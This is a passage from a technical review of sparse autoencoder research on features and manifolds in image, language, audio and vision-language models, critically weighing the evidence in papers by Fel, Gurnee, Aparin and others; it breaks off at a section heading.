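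The argument from attention is suggestive but incomplete, because a head averages value vectors computed separately for each image, while the hypothesis requires landmarks that stay fixed across images. A transformer layer also adds the head outputs to its own input and then applies a nonlinear step, and either operation can move the result outside the region. DINOv2's training gives the hypothesis some independent support, since it teaches the network to match images and patches to 128,000 learned prototypes using weights that add up to 1.

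The two hypotheses differ most clearly on steering. If a feature is a direction, adding more of it should keep strengthening the feature. If it is a landmark, steering should help only until the activation reaches the landmark, because going further takes the activation outside the region the network normally uses. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the benefits of steering with SAE latents often level off or reverse. But a network that uses ordinary directions only within a limited range would behave similarly. A sharper test would be whether moving towards a landmark works better than moving the same distance along an SAE direction.

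Fel and colleagues describe their own tests as "compatible evidence, not proof", which is fair:

- *Paths between tokens.* Moving in a straight line from one token's activation to another's quickly leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. But a Minkowski sum of such regions has no dents or holes, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result fits the hypothesis only if the two tokens use different groups, or if real activations fill the region very unevenly.
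- *Reconstruction from landmarks.* Weighted averages of only ten landmarks per image rebuilt its tokens as well as the SAE did. However, the method chose new landmarks for every image, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all of them. The result mostly confirms that each image occupies few dimensions.
- *Groups.* After sorting, the landmarks fell into blocks that tend to be active together, as the hypothesis requires. The SAE's latents showed no such clear groups.

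Even if the hypothesis is true, researchers cannot identify the groups from one layer's activations alone. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also of three line segments, so someone who saw only the hexagon could not tell which shapes had produced it. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers would also need the attention weights and activations of earlier layers.

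### Blocks of directions

A less drastic change is to keep the sum but let each feature have several directions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, start from a model of how activations arise. Each input activates a few features, and each active feature contributes a point on its own low-dimensional manifold. They assume that each manifold fits inside a flat subspace of b dimensions, so that

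x = Σ_{g∈S} z_g D_g + noise

where D_g is a block of b perpendicular directions and z_g is a list of b numbers. With b = 1, this is the model behind an ordinary SAE, apart from the signs that the numbers may take.

Block-sparse featurizers are autoencoders built on this model. The encoder computes a vector z_g of b numbers for each block, keeps the k blocks whose vectors have the greatest length ‖z_g‖, and sets the rest to zero. The kept blocks retain all b numbers, which may be negative. The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows which version. Selecting by length makes sense because the axes inside a block are arbitrary, and rotating them changes the individual numbers but not the length. Independent subspace analysis measured a group of filters in a similar way but discarded the position within the group, which a block-sparse featurizer keeps.

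Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tested three versions on artificial data made by adding points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block explained. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best possible score of 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53.

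The SAE score is low partly by definition, because each latent has one direction, and one direction can explain at most half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle. Several latents together could still describe the circle well. The data also follow exactly the model that the featurizers assume, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for a real network.

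The researchers compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, using blocks of directions and using an SAE. The total has four parts: which blocks or directions are active, their values, the remaining error, and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits on the first part. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes log₂ C(8192, 16), or about 164 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If each block has three directions, using an SAE of the same size would mean identifying 48 directions out of 24,576, which takes about 497 bits. But an SAE can combine any directions, so blocks give a shorter description only if directions tend to be active in fixed groups.

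Fel, Jacobs and colleagues measured description length at 80% explained variance, because DINOv3's classification and segmentation hardly suffer at that accuracy, though depth estimation needs about 90%. When the directions in a block had to be perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Without that constraint, the best size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes best. Description lengths near the minimum differed little, and the team trusted the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

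They also measured how many of its dimensions a block uses, mainly with the stable rank, which is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and b if it is spread evenly over b directions. The stable rank levelled off at about three on average, even for blocks with 16 directions, so they concluded that DINOv3's concepts typically have two to four dimensions. But the stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. By another measure, the effective rank, two of the three versions used roughly 60–66% of a 16-direction block, or about ten dimensions. So "two to four" is best read as the number of dimensions that dominate a typical block.

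A block with several dimensions might contain several ordinary features that tend to appear together, rather than one multidimensional feature. Grouping would shorten the description in either case, so the researchers looked for blocks with a clear meaning. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun, and found one block whose norm followed the brightness of the scene and another whose norm followed the amount of shadow, whichever object was shown. This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from objects, but weaker evidence for multidimensional features, since brightness is a single quantity and a single direction might track it too.

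The paper also trained a featurizer on SDXL, an image generator, and moved the activation within single blocks during generation. Different positions in a "pretzel" block produced different kinds of pretzel. The paper shows example images but doesn't measure the results against steering with an SAE, so it is hard to tell how much the blocks helped.

### One manifold behind the curve detectors

InceptionV1's curve detectors make a better test because researchers already knew what they respond to. Individual neurons cover some angles, and Gorton's SAE latents cover many of the angles the neurons miss. When Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trained a featurizer with 16 directions per block, a single block was active for curves at every angle.

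As an artificial curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop in activation space. This loop is the sum of parts that repeat once per turn, twice per turn, and so on. The first three parts account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The part that repeats twice per turn is the same for a curve and that curve turned upside down, which may explain why some of InceptionV1's neurons respond to both.

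Any loop can be split up in this way, so the higher parts could be noise. A control experiment kept only the once-per-turn part of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The twice- and three-times-per-turn parts each fell to 0.04% of the variance, so the pattern comes from the network.

Gorton's latents for different angles can be counted as many features or, equally well, as slices of one feature, the angle of a curve. Even as one feature, the loop needs more than the two dimensions of a plain circle. Each of its periodic components spans a plane, so capturing 89% of the variance requires three components, or six dimensions.

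Fel, Jacobs and colleagues go further and call the separate SAE latents an artefact of the method. That seems too strong, because InceptionV1's own neurons also respond to narrow ranges of angle. Narrowly tuned detectors produce these same higher-frequency components, since a wave that repeats once per turn cannot form a sharp peak on its own. The single manifold and the family of detectors are two descriptions of the same activations. The manifold is a simpler description of what the network represents, but the detectors may be closer to how the next layer uses the activations.

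### Features in a hierarchy

Features can also overlap because some are special cases of others. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) consider a tree of concepts in which "dog" might be the parent of "poodle" and "beagle". Building on earlier findings in language models, they assume that directions at different levels are perpendicular, while those at the same level may overlap. This assumption, which they call conditional orthogonality, relaxes the claim that all directions are nearly perpendicular.

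Overlapping directions are a problem for an ordinary SAE because its encoder compares the input with every direction at once. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the input is twice the first one. The second direction then gets a score of 1.2, although it isn't part of the input. Costa and colleagues replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that works in steps. Starting with the remainder r equal to the input x, it repeatedly

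- finds the direction Dⱼ with the largest overlap Dⱼ · r;
- records that overlap as the value of latent j;
- subtracts (Dⱼ · r)Dⱼ from r.

In the example, the first step removes the whole input, leaving nothing for the second direction to match. Subtraction also makes the remainder perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so the next direction chosen tends to describe something different.

The test used an artificial tree of 20 concepts, with 11 at the top level, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs mixed the children's directions with their parents'. A Matryoshka SAE, which is designed to learn features at several levels, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Only matching pursuit recovered both the separate levels and the sibling relations, and it also failed when siblings overlapped strongly.

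On four image models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, Costa and colleagues found that the matching pursuit SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents. This is consistent with a hierarchy of features, but a better search for the right latents may be enough to explain the gain. Choi and colleagues, who assumed no hierarchy, also improved reconstruction by replacing the encoder with a slower optimisation.

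The geometry of these dictionaries is more informative. Costa and colleagues measured the largest total overlap between one direction and a group of others. Matching pursuit had a higher value than ordinary SAEs over the whole dictionary, but a lower one among latents active on the same input. As in Costa and Tolooshams' SAEs, more overlap in the dictionary did not mean more interference. Matching pursuit avoids choosing similar directions together, so this result doesn't prove that the image model also avoids using them together. But it shows that the clusters in DINOv2's dictionary would be harmless if the network rarely used two members of a cluster at once.

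### Curved features in language models

Language models have curved features too. Engels and colleagues (2024) reported that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one ordered concept and plotted the activations from layer 19. Days formed a loop, ages and temperatures formed smooth curves, and colours formed a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually.

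*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, which vary in length, so it has to track the number of characters since the last line break.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. The count therefore does not appear to be a single direction, although a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 0.985. A learned dictionary covered the curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts, and the ranges widened as the counts grew. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to the curve detectors in image models. The leading parts of InceptionV1's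 curve loop also take up six dimensions.

One proposed reason for the curve is that it keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable using only six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or need activations of very different lengths. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. The curve also lets certain attention heads detect when the end of a line is near. They rotate it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A head could not do this with a single direction, because rotation needs at least two dimensions.

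Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only when the next token should have been a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

SAEs divide such curves into pieces in language models as well. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own part, and few are active together. In dilution, many overlapping latents together represent the manifold. They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, each with several sizes and levels of sparsity. The SAEs showed dilution, in that explaining a manifold well took many more latents than it has dimensions. For example, when representing calendar years, many of the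 SAEs learned some latents that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others that indicated the decade.

Cosine similarity did not separate the latents for colours, days and temperatures into three groups, but statistics of which latents were active together did. These statistics also captured cases where latents excluded each other because they covered different parts of the same curve. The weak correlation in DINOv2 between joint activity and similarity of direction may have a similar cause, since two latents for neighbouring parts of a manifold can point in similar directions but seldom be active together.

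These studies are not fully independent, because Thomas Fel co-wrote the work on DINOv2, block-sparse featurizers, matching pursuit and Llama. The strongest evidence that a model uses a curve in its calculations comes from a study by a different group, Gurnee and colleagues.

### Circles made of separate features

Months can form a circle even when each month is a separate one-dimensional feature. In Prieto and colleagues' word network, co-occurrence alone produced this arrangement, and the sum of directions described the activations exactly. A circle is therefore compatible with the fourth claim, as long as separate features can explain its shape.

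The effect depends on the network's width. As Prieto and colleagues widened their network, the directions for the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared. The ordered arrangement of the first ten Roman numerals persisted to greater widths. If a shape results from fitting correlated features into too few dimensions, it should fade in wider networks.

A circle can also arise because the network needs it for a calculation, like the map in Prieto and colleagues' city experiment. They also found this in a small network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. The network arranged the numbers in circles because it used their sines and cosines to calculate. It was 94% accurate when they kept only the sine and cosine directions, but accuracy fell to 3% when they removed them.

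By this standard, the character count is a true manifold. No token can have two counts at once, so co-occurrence cannot explain why neighbouring counts lie close together. The attention heads also use the shape to compare numbers. The days of the week in Llama are less clearly a manifold. The gradual change from Wednesday to Thursday shows that the model responds to positions between the two, but a mixture of two separate features could produce the same change.

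It is also uncertain why InceptionV1's curve features form a loop, since neighbouring angles occur together in real outlines. The null test shows only that the loop comes from the network. One could train wider versions of InceptionV1 and see whether separate directions replace the loop.

Image and language models therefore both have curved features, which SAEs tend to break up. Image models may still have more curved features, since angle, position, lighting and colour all vary continuously, while many properties of text, such as which word or language it contains, do not. Existing measurements cannot settle this, because the figure of two to four dimensions is an average over a whole DINOv3 dictionary, whereas the examples from language models are concepts that researchers chose for their natural order. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language and video less well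 than still images, because features in language and video may be organised by time or hierarchy instead.

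## Speech, music and environmental sound

Audio networks cut a recording into short frames of equal length, often 20 or 40 milliseconds, and treat each frame as a token. A vowel lasts several frames and a bar of music around a hundred, so a single token holds much less information than a word or an image patch. Most properties of a sound stay the same over many consecutive tokens.

Most SAE studies of sound concern one of three kinds of network, or generators built on top of them:

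- *Speech recognisers* turn speech into text. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of speech in many languages.
- *Self-supervised encoders* learn without transcripts. HuBERT receives recordings with some stretches hidden and predicts a label for each hidden frame. The labels come from an earlier round of its own training.
- *Neural codecs* compress sound and rebuild it. An encoder turns each frame into a vector, a quantiser approximates the vector with entries from fixed lists called codebooks, and a decoder turns the result back into sound. Many speech and music generators work by predicting these entries.

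A speech recogniser can discard echo, background noise and much about the speaker's voice, whereas a codec has to keep whatever a listener would notice. Codecs might therefore need more active features per frame, and a result for one kind of network may not hold for another.

### Latents that recur

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small. Both models produce 50 frames per second, each represented by a 768-dimensional vector. Each SAE has 6,144 latents and was trained on about 2,800 hours of audio, of which roughly 45% was music, 40% speech and 15% other sounds. The researchers set the average number of active latents to 50 per frame as a compromise between accuracy and sparsity.

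They report that more than half of the latents recur when training starts from different random weights. Two latents count as a match if the frames on which both fire make up more than half of the frames on which either fires. On recorded speech, the figures for HuBERT are:

| HuBERT layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a match in a second run | 419 | 1,768 | 2,930 | 4,295 | 3,164 |
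| Share of the 6,144 latents | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Latents with a match in Whisper | 50 | 95 | 65 | 125 | 180 |

The figure of "more than half" holds for only two of these five layers, and the share also depends on the type of recording. At layer 12, 37% of latents had a match on music and 30% on environmental sounds. For Whisper, the paper compares only earlier and later stages of the same training run, which is a much easier test.

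The 4,295 recurring latents at layer 10 still far outnumber HuBERT's 768 dimensions, and few duplicate one another. This is the same kind of evidence for superposition as Choi and colleagues' 9,000 recurring directions in CLIP, and it has the same weaknesses.

Hardly any HuBERT latents match Whisper latents. Aparin and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the models' different training data and objectives, but the measure probably exaggerates the difference, because a small shift in timing can stop two latents for the same feature from matching. For example, if two latents each respond to the same sound for three frames, but one starts a frame (20 milliseconds) later, they share only two of the four frames in which either is active. They don't count as a match because they would have to share more than half.

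### What the latents respond to

Aparin and colleagues matched latents to speech sounds using 1,000 recordings in which every frame was marked with its phoneme, a basic sound of a language such as the "b" in "bat". They labeled a latent with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames on which the latent fired. They then counted a frame as correct if at least one of its active latents was labeled with that frame's phoneme. On this measure, Whisper's last layer scored 0.92 and HuBERT's scored 0.89.

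The standard is lenient because a frame counts as correct if any one of its phoneme labels is right, and with about 50 latents active, it may have several. The paper gives no score for random latents or raw neurons. The result shows that the dictionaries contain latents tuned to phonemes, but not that a frame's code identifies its phoneme.

Other latents respond to events that last longer than a phoneme. One in HuBERT's fourth layer detects whispering with an F1 score of 0.6 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases detected). Both models have latents for laughter, sighs and sneezes, and two latents in HuBERT's eleventh layer mark the beginning and end of speech. No single latent reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

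Environmental sounds also lack a distinct group of latents. Aparin and colleagues assigned latents to speech, music or other sounds by how often they fired on each. The speech latents mostly formed a separate set, but nearly all the latents for other sounds also belonged to the music set. The networks may use the same features for both, since a ringing alarm and a held note have much in common. But the SAEs were also trained on three times as much music, which would favour latents that fit music.

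Aparin and colleagues also compared latents with brain activity, using electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of 19 people listening to an audiobook for 15 minutes each. They modelled the signal r at one electrode as a delayed and weighted copy of a latent's activity s:

r(t) = Σ_τ w(τ) s(t − τ) + error

If the weight w(τ) is reliably different from zero, the EEG signal follows the latent with a delay of τ. Aparin and colleagues used six minutes of the recordings to choose the delays and the other nine to test them. They tested 1,000 latents from each model, and about 1% of Whisper's and 1.5% of HuBERT's passed after correction for multiple tests. Many of the latents that passed fire on particular vowels.

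Chance probably doesn't explain these 25 or so latents, but they are a very small fraction of those tested, and all the data come from a single electrode. Vowels are also among the loudest parts of speech, so the latents and the EEG could both be following loudness. Ruling this out would require adding loudness to the model as a second predictor. The result is not evidence that the brain uses a sparse code for sound. Other researchers have tested that hypothesis by recording from individual neurons.

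### How many latents it takes to remove a concept

Aparin and colleagues found that one or two latents in HuBERT's dictionary are enough for a classifier to tell one vowel from the others, but that removing a vowel requires deleting many more. They used recordings of five people reading out letters of the alphabet. To remove a vowel, they ranked the latents by how well each one distinguished it, deleted them in that order, and trained a new classifier on the rest after each deletion. The classifiers could still recognise "A" until about 1,152 latents, or 19% of the dictionary, had been deleted. They recognised the other vowels fairly well until more than 27% were gone, so the latents for different vowels are partly separate. Removing the information that distinguishes five English accents required deleting about 2,000 latents.

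Aparin and colleagues contrast this with text, where they say tens of latents are enough to remove gender or occupation. They conclude that speech is coded more redundantly, with its concepts spread over more latents. However, the counts for speech and text come from very different tests.

The text study that Aparin and colleagues cite is about hazardous biology rather than gender or occupation. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small language models fail multiple-choice questions on the subject. Intervening on 10 to 20 latents worked, but only when they forced the latents to large negative values. Setting latents to zero, which is closer to what Aparin and colleagues did, was ineffective. Farrell and colleagues measured only whether the model still answered correctly, not whether a classifier could find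 the knowledge in its activations. In one of the two models, pushing activations along random directions worked just as well, so the wrong answers may have come partly from general disruption.

Other text studies do remove gender. They use short professional biographies and try to stop a classifier from relying on a person's gender when it predicts their occupation:

- *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, deletes the latents that contribute most to a gender classifier and measures how much the accuracy on occupations improves. The occupation classifier is not retrained. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that with 500 deleted latents this score falls as an SAE trains for longer, and advises against using it.
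- *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a search over 1 to 200 deleted latents for the number that gave the best accuracy on occupations. Part of the benefit disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier.
- *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that gender leakage stayed near 50%, the target for balanced data, even with a retrained classifier.

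Even the retrained classifiers in these studies learn to predict occupation. The speech experiments set a much harder test, because each new classifier learns to detect the property that the researchers are trying to delete and will use any trace that remains.

*AudioSAE* shows how much the result depends on the test. The count of more than 1,000 latents for a vowel comes from a classifier without regularisation, meaning it had no penalty on large weights. With ordinary regularisation, deleting 160 to 400 latents was enough for the same recordings and dictionary. Neither number is clearly right, because the regularised classifier may miss information that is still there, while the unregularised one had more latents than training examples and often failed to converge.

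A weaker test also points to a small number of latents for speech. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected 30 latents that fire more often for women and 30 that fire more often for men in each of five codecs. When they set these to zero in recordings of women, a separate classifier became much less likely to label the voices female in all five codecs. Zeroing random latents, which they tried in only one codec, hardly changed the predictions. The edited voices may sound male rather than neutral, so the test doesn't show that gender information was fully removed, but changing the predictions took only tens of latents.

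The concepts also differ in how many features they involve. An accent combines many habits, such as how a person pronounces each vowel and where their pitch rises, while an occupation may depend on a few words in a biography. If an accent consists of a hundred habits, removing it means deleting at least a hundred features, even if the network represents each habit only once. Speech may still be more redundant than text. Two latents are enough to recognise a vowel, but removing it takes hundreds, which shows that many latents carry information about it. No one seems to have measured this gap for text in the same way. A fair comparison would remove gender from both a speech encoder and a language model, using dictionaries of the same relative size and retraining a gender classifier after every deletion.

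### Codecs

Aparin and colleagues also trained an SAE on EnCodec, a widely used codec, but left it out of their analysis because its latent space was not sparse enough. The number of latents that ever fired was close to the number of dimensions, so the SAE had not learned an overcomplete dictionary.

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents on three audio compressors. For EnCodec, between 55% and 95% of the latents were inactive at a time. Even with 95% inactive, the smallest dictionary would use about 100 latents to represent a vector of only 128 numbers, which is hardly sparse. However, these SAEs used an L1 penalty, and L1 SAEs also made CLIP look much denser than TopK SAEs did. EnCodec may be a poor case for superposition, or it may need a better SAE.

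The same method gave very sparse codes for WavTokenizer, another codec, with 99.3% to 99.9% of latents inactive. Paek and colleagues suggest that WavTokenizer's tokens already separate features well. But its quantiser chooses every vector from a fixed list. If that list is shorter than the SAE's dictionary, the SAE could give each entry its own latent. It would then reconstruct every vector without explaining any of them, which is the failure Gao and colleagues warned about.

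Paek and colleagues then tested which properties a linear classifier could predict from the latents. Across the three compressors, it identified pitch with 75% to 87% accuracy from 66 possible values. It did much worse on timbre, the quality that makes a flute sound different from a violin, with 17% to 46% accuracy from 20 possible values. They report no scores for classifiers trained on the original vectors, so the results show that the latents keep information about pitch but don't show whether the SAE made that information easier to read.

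In an earlier paper with the same main title as their study of voices, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared how well SAE latents preserve accent in four codecs. They trained a classifier to tell American from British speakers, first on the codec's own vectors and then on the latents, and measured the drop in F1. They also split the latents' activity into two parts: which latents are active, and a sorted list of how strongly, without their identities. With the smallest dictionary and the fewest active latents, the drops in percentage points were:

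| Codec | All information | Only which latents | Only how strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 17 | 39 | 20 |
| DAC | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Mimi | 6 | 8 | 39 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 5 | 7 | 24 |

Mimi and SpeechTokenizer were trained partly to imitate self-supervised speech encoders, and most of their information about accent lies in which latents are active, as expected if latents stand for separate features. For EnCodec and DAC, whose training concentrates on the sound itself, a list of activation strengths is more informative than which latents are active. It is hard to see how such a list could describe an accent. The recordings come from 11 datasets, so the strengths may partly reflect recording conditions that vary with accent.

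Wang and colleagues set the number of active latents in proportion to the codec's width, so EnCodec had only seven, compared with 52 for DAC. That may account for some of EnCodec's poor result. EnCodec's F1 fell less at a lower bitrate, by 7 to 10 points at 1.5 kilobits per second compared with 16 to 20 at 6 kilobits per second. A lower bitrate means fewer codebooks and so fewer possible vectors, which should make a sparse description easier.

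These SAEs worked on the average of all frames in a recording. An average mixes features that were active at different moments, so the study can't show how many features share a single frame.

### Music

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) studied two sizes of MusicGen, a network that generates music. They averaged each latent's activity over whole clips of about ten seconds because a 20-millisecond frame of music is too short for a person to interpret. They found latents for taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Other latents responded to things with no standard name, such as assorted electronic beeps.

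Singh and colleagues kept only latents that fired in 1% to 25% of clips. In the second layer of the larger model, the number that remained ranged from 12 to 2,344 across four combinations of dictionary size and number of active latents. The smaller model never had more than 59 in any layer. They take the difference between the models as a sign that larger networks organise music more interpretably. That may be right, but the count varies nearly 200-fold with the SAE's settings, so it is weak evidence of how many features either network has.

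Before this filtering, a few latents fired in many clips and most fired rarely. Word frequencies in text are similarly uneven, but the two distributions are not directly comparable because a latent active for a single frame counts as present in the whole clip.

Music is also a good place to look for features that belong together, because moving a chord up by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano, gives another chord of the same type. After 12 steps it returns to the same note names. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, used this to look for groups of latents in two music encoders, MuQ and MusicFM:

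1. They made versions of each song at three adjacent pitches and trained one SAE on each version.
2. They forced the three SAEs to use the same numbered latents at the same moment. If latent 5 responds to C major in one SAE, latent 5 in the next should respond to C sharp major.
3. For each latent in the middle SAE, they searched the same dictionary for the latent that best matched its shifted version, and called this its successor.
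4. They followed the successors from one latent to the next.

Some chains returned to their starting point after 12 steps, forming rings. One ring covered the major chords, and another the minor chords. A third depended on the key of the song, and its latents fired only on the chord built on the fourth note of the major scale. In a song in B flat major, for example, a latent in this ring fired when the chord was based on E flat.

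The training encourages latents to have successors but doesn't require the chains to close after 12 steps, so the rings reflect something about the encoders. They are not evidence of curved features, however, because Lin and Xia recovered an order among latents and did not measure the shape that their directions form. Twelve separate chord features, each with its own direction, would produce the same ring. Chords resemble the months in Prieto and colleagues' word network more than the angles of a curve, since most Western music has no chord halfway between C major and C sharp major.

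### Language models that hear and speak

Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, trained SAEs on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes both sound and text as input, with a limit of 250 active latents per token. They had other models describe the clips that activated each latent most, and compared the descriptions with the labels in a collection of everyday sounds. The latents reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.08 for Qwen2-Audio's neurons. Experts rated the descriptions of 50 latents at 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.1 for neurons.

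This is good evidence that single neurons are a poor guide to what such a model represents. The size of the gap is less certain, because there were eight times as many latents as neurons, which gave the latents more chances to match a label. The scores also depended heavily on how the clips were chosen, and the F1 for latents fell to 0.15 with randomly chosen clips.

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing text and speech directly. It studies CosyVoice3, whose language model takes in text and then produces 25 speech tokens per second. Text and speech pass through the same layers, and the same dictionary of 16,384 latents describes both, with an average of 50 active.

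In the fourth layer, the SAE explained 99.2% of the variance for speech and 98.6% for text. By layer 20 it explained less for both, and speech was 8 percentage points below text. A shortage of speech latents is unlikely to be the reason, because 74% of the latents in that layer responded mainly to speech. Speech seems harder to describe sparsely there, but the text tokens may also be easier to rebuild, because the network is by then preparing its next speech token and may no longer keep much detail about the text. The comparison would be more convincing in a network that has to produce both speech and text.

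Koriagin and colleagues also tested whether a language model's descriptions of latents could predict which new examples would activate them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, descriptions of text latents scored 0.92 and those of speech latents 0.65. The low score for speech may be due more to the describing model than to the latents, since the model had to work out from a one-second clip what a latent had detected in 40 milliseconds.

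Some latents responded to both text and speech, such as one for the sound "ohl", whether written or spoken. These mixed latents made up 47% of the dictionary at layer 12 but only 4% at layer 20. Their descriptions scored just 0.56 at layer 20, so many of them may have no meaning shared by text and speech tokens.

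## Models that combine images and text

By layer 20 of CosyVoice3, few latents still responded to both text and speech. A model that combines images and text could similarly represent "dog" twice, once for photographs and once for words, or it could use one representation for both. The difference affects any count of features, because a network with two versions of every concept needs up to twice as many directions.

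Two designs are common:

- *Joint embedding models*, such as CLIP, have one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its whole input into a single vector, called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar.
- *Language models with image input*, such as LLaVA, convert image patches into vectors of the same width as the model's text tokens. Image tokens and text tokens then pass through the same layers in one sequence.

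Results for joint embedding models may not hold for language models that also take images, or vice versa. A joint embedding model represents images and text in a shared space only at its final vectors, whereas a language model processes both with the same weights through dozens of layers.

### The modality gap and the modality split

During training, CLIP compares each caption with many images and each image with many captions, and learns to give the matching pair the highest similarity. Even so, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, with image embeddings closer to one another than to text embeddings. This separation is called the modality gap.

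The gap can persist through training because only relative similarity matters. Suppose every image embedding has the value 0.5 in one dimension, every text embedding has −0.5 there, and the other dimensions represent content. That dimension lowers the dot product of every image with every caption by 0.25, so the best match for each stays the same.

The modality split occurs in the dictionary rather than the embeddings. An SAE trained on image and text embeddings often uses different latents for the same concept in each modality. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) defines the extreme case, in which no image shares an active latent with any text. A gap doesn't have to cause a split. In the example above, an SAE could use one latent for "image", one for "text", and shared latents for all the content.

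### Latents that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for the split in four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, and gave each latent i a modality score:

scoreᵢ = (average of zᵢ on images) / (average of zᵢ on images + average of zᵢ on text)

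Here zᵢ is the latent's value. A score of 1 means the latent responds only to images, and 0 means it responds only to text. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Some were around one half, but those latents were weak, and almost all of the total activation belonged to latents for a single modality.

The mix of training data does not explain this, because the most active latents for each modality stayed much the same when Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the mix from five images per text to five texts per image. These latents also recurred between training runs. In five runs on SigLIP2 with 4,096 latents each, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.16 over the whole dictionary, but 0.92 for the 512 most active latents, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Common latents stood for things like "red" or "two women", and rare ones for things like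 yaks.

This stability gives the superposition hypothesis only limited support. The 512 stable latents do not show that SigLIP2 has more features than dimensions, because even its smallest version has 768 dimensions. Sharing dimensions is most useful for rare features, which the SAEs failed to find reliably.

A latent that responds only to images might encode "this is an image". To check, the researchers projected all the embeddings onto each latent's direction and measured how well the projections separated images from text. Many of the most active directions separated them almost perfectly. But a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, even though their latents responded to only one modality.

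The SAE's sparsity rule can produce this combination. Suppose a latent for dogs scores 0.35 on photographs of dogs and 0.25 on captions about dogs, and the cutoff for being among the k largest is 0.30. The latent will be active only for the photographs. Because a small difference in the embeddings becomes an all-or-nothing difference in the latents, modality scores can exaggerate how separately a model treats images and text. Kaushik and colleagues note that matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, finds more latents shared between modalities, which offers some support for this explanation.

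If most latents respond to one modality, something must still connect them, because CLIP does match images with captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for pairs of latents that form a bridge. For latents i and j with dictionary directions dᵢ and dⱼ, the bridge score is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ on an image × zⱼ on its caption) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

Two latents score highly as a pair if they are active together on matching images and captions and also point in similar directions. For example, an image latent for surfboards was linked to a cluster of related text latents.

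The bridge scores for all pairs of latents add up to the average dot product between the reconstructed embeddings of matching images and captions, so they show which pairs of latents make matching embeddings similar. However, a pair could also score high because one latent is active on nearly every image and the other on nearly every caption, which wouldn't help the model choose the right caption. Subtracting the same score computed on mismatched images and captions would remove such pairs.

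### The same concept in two directions

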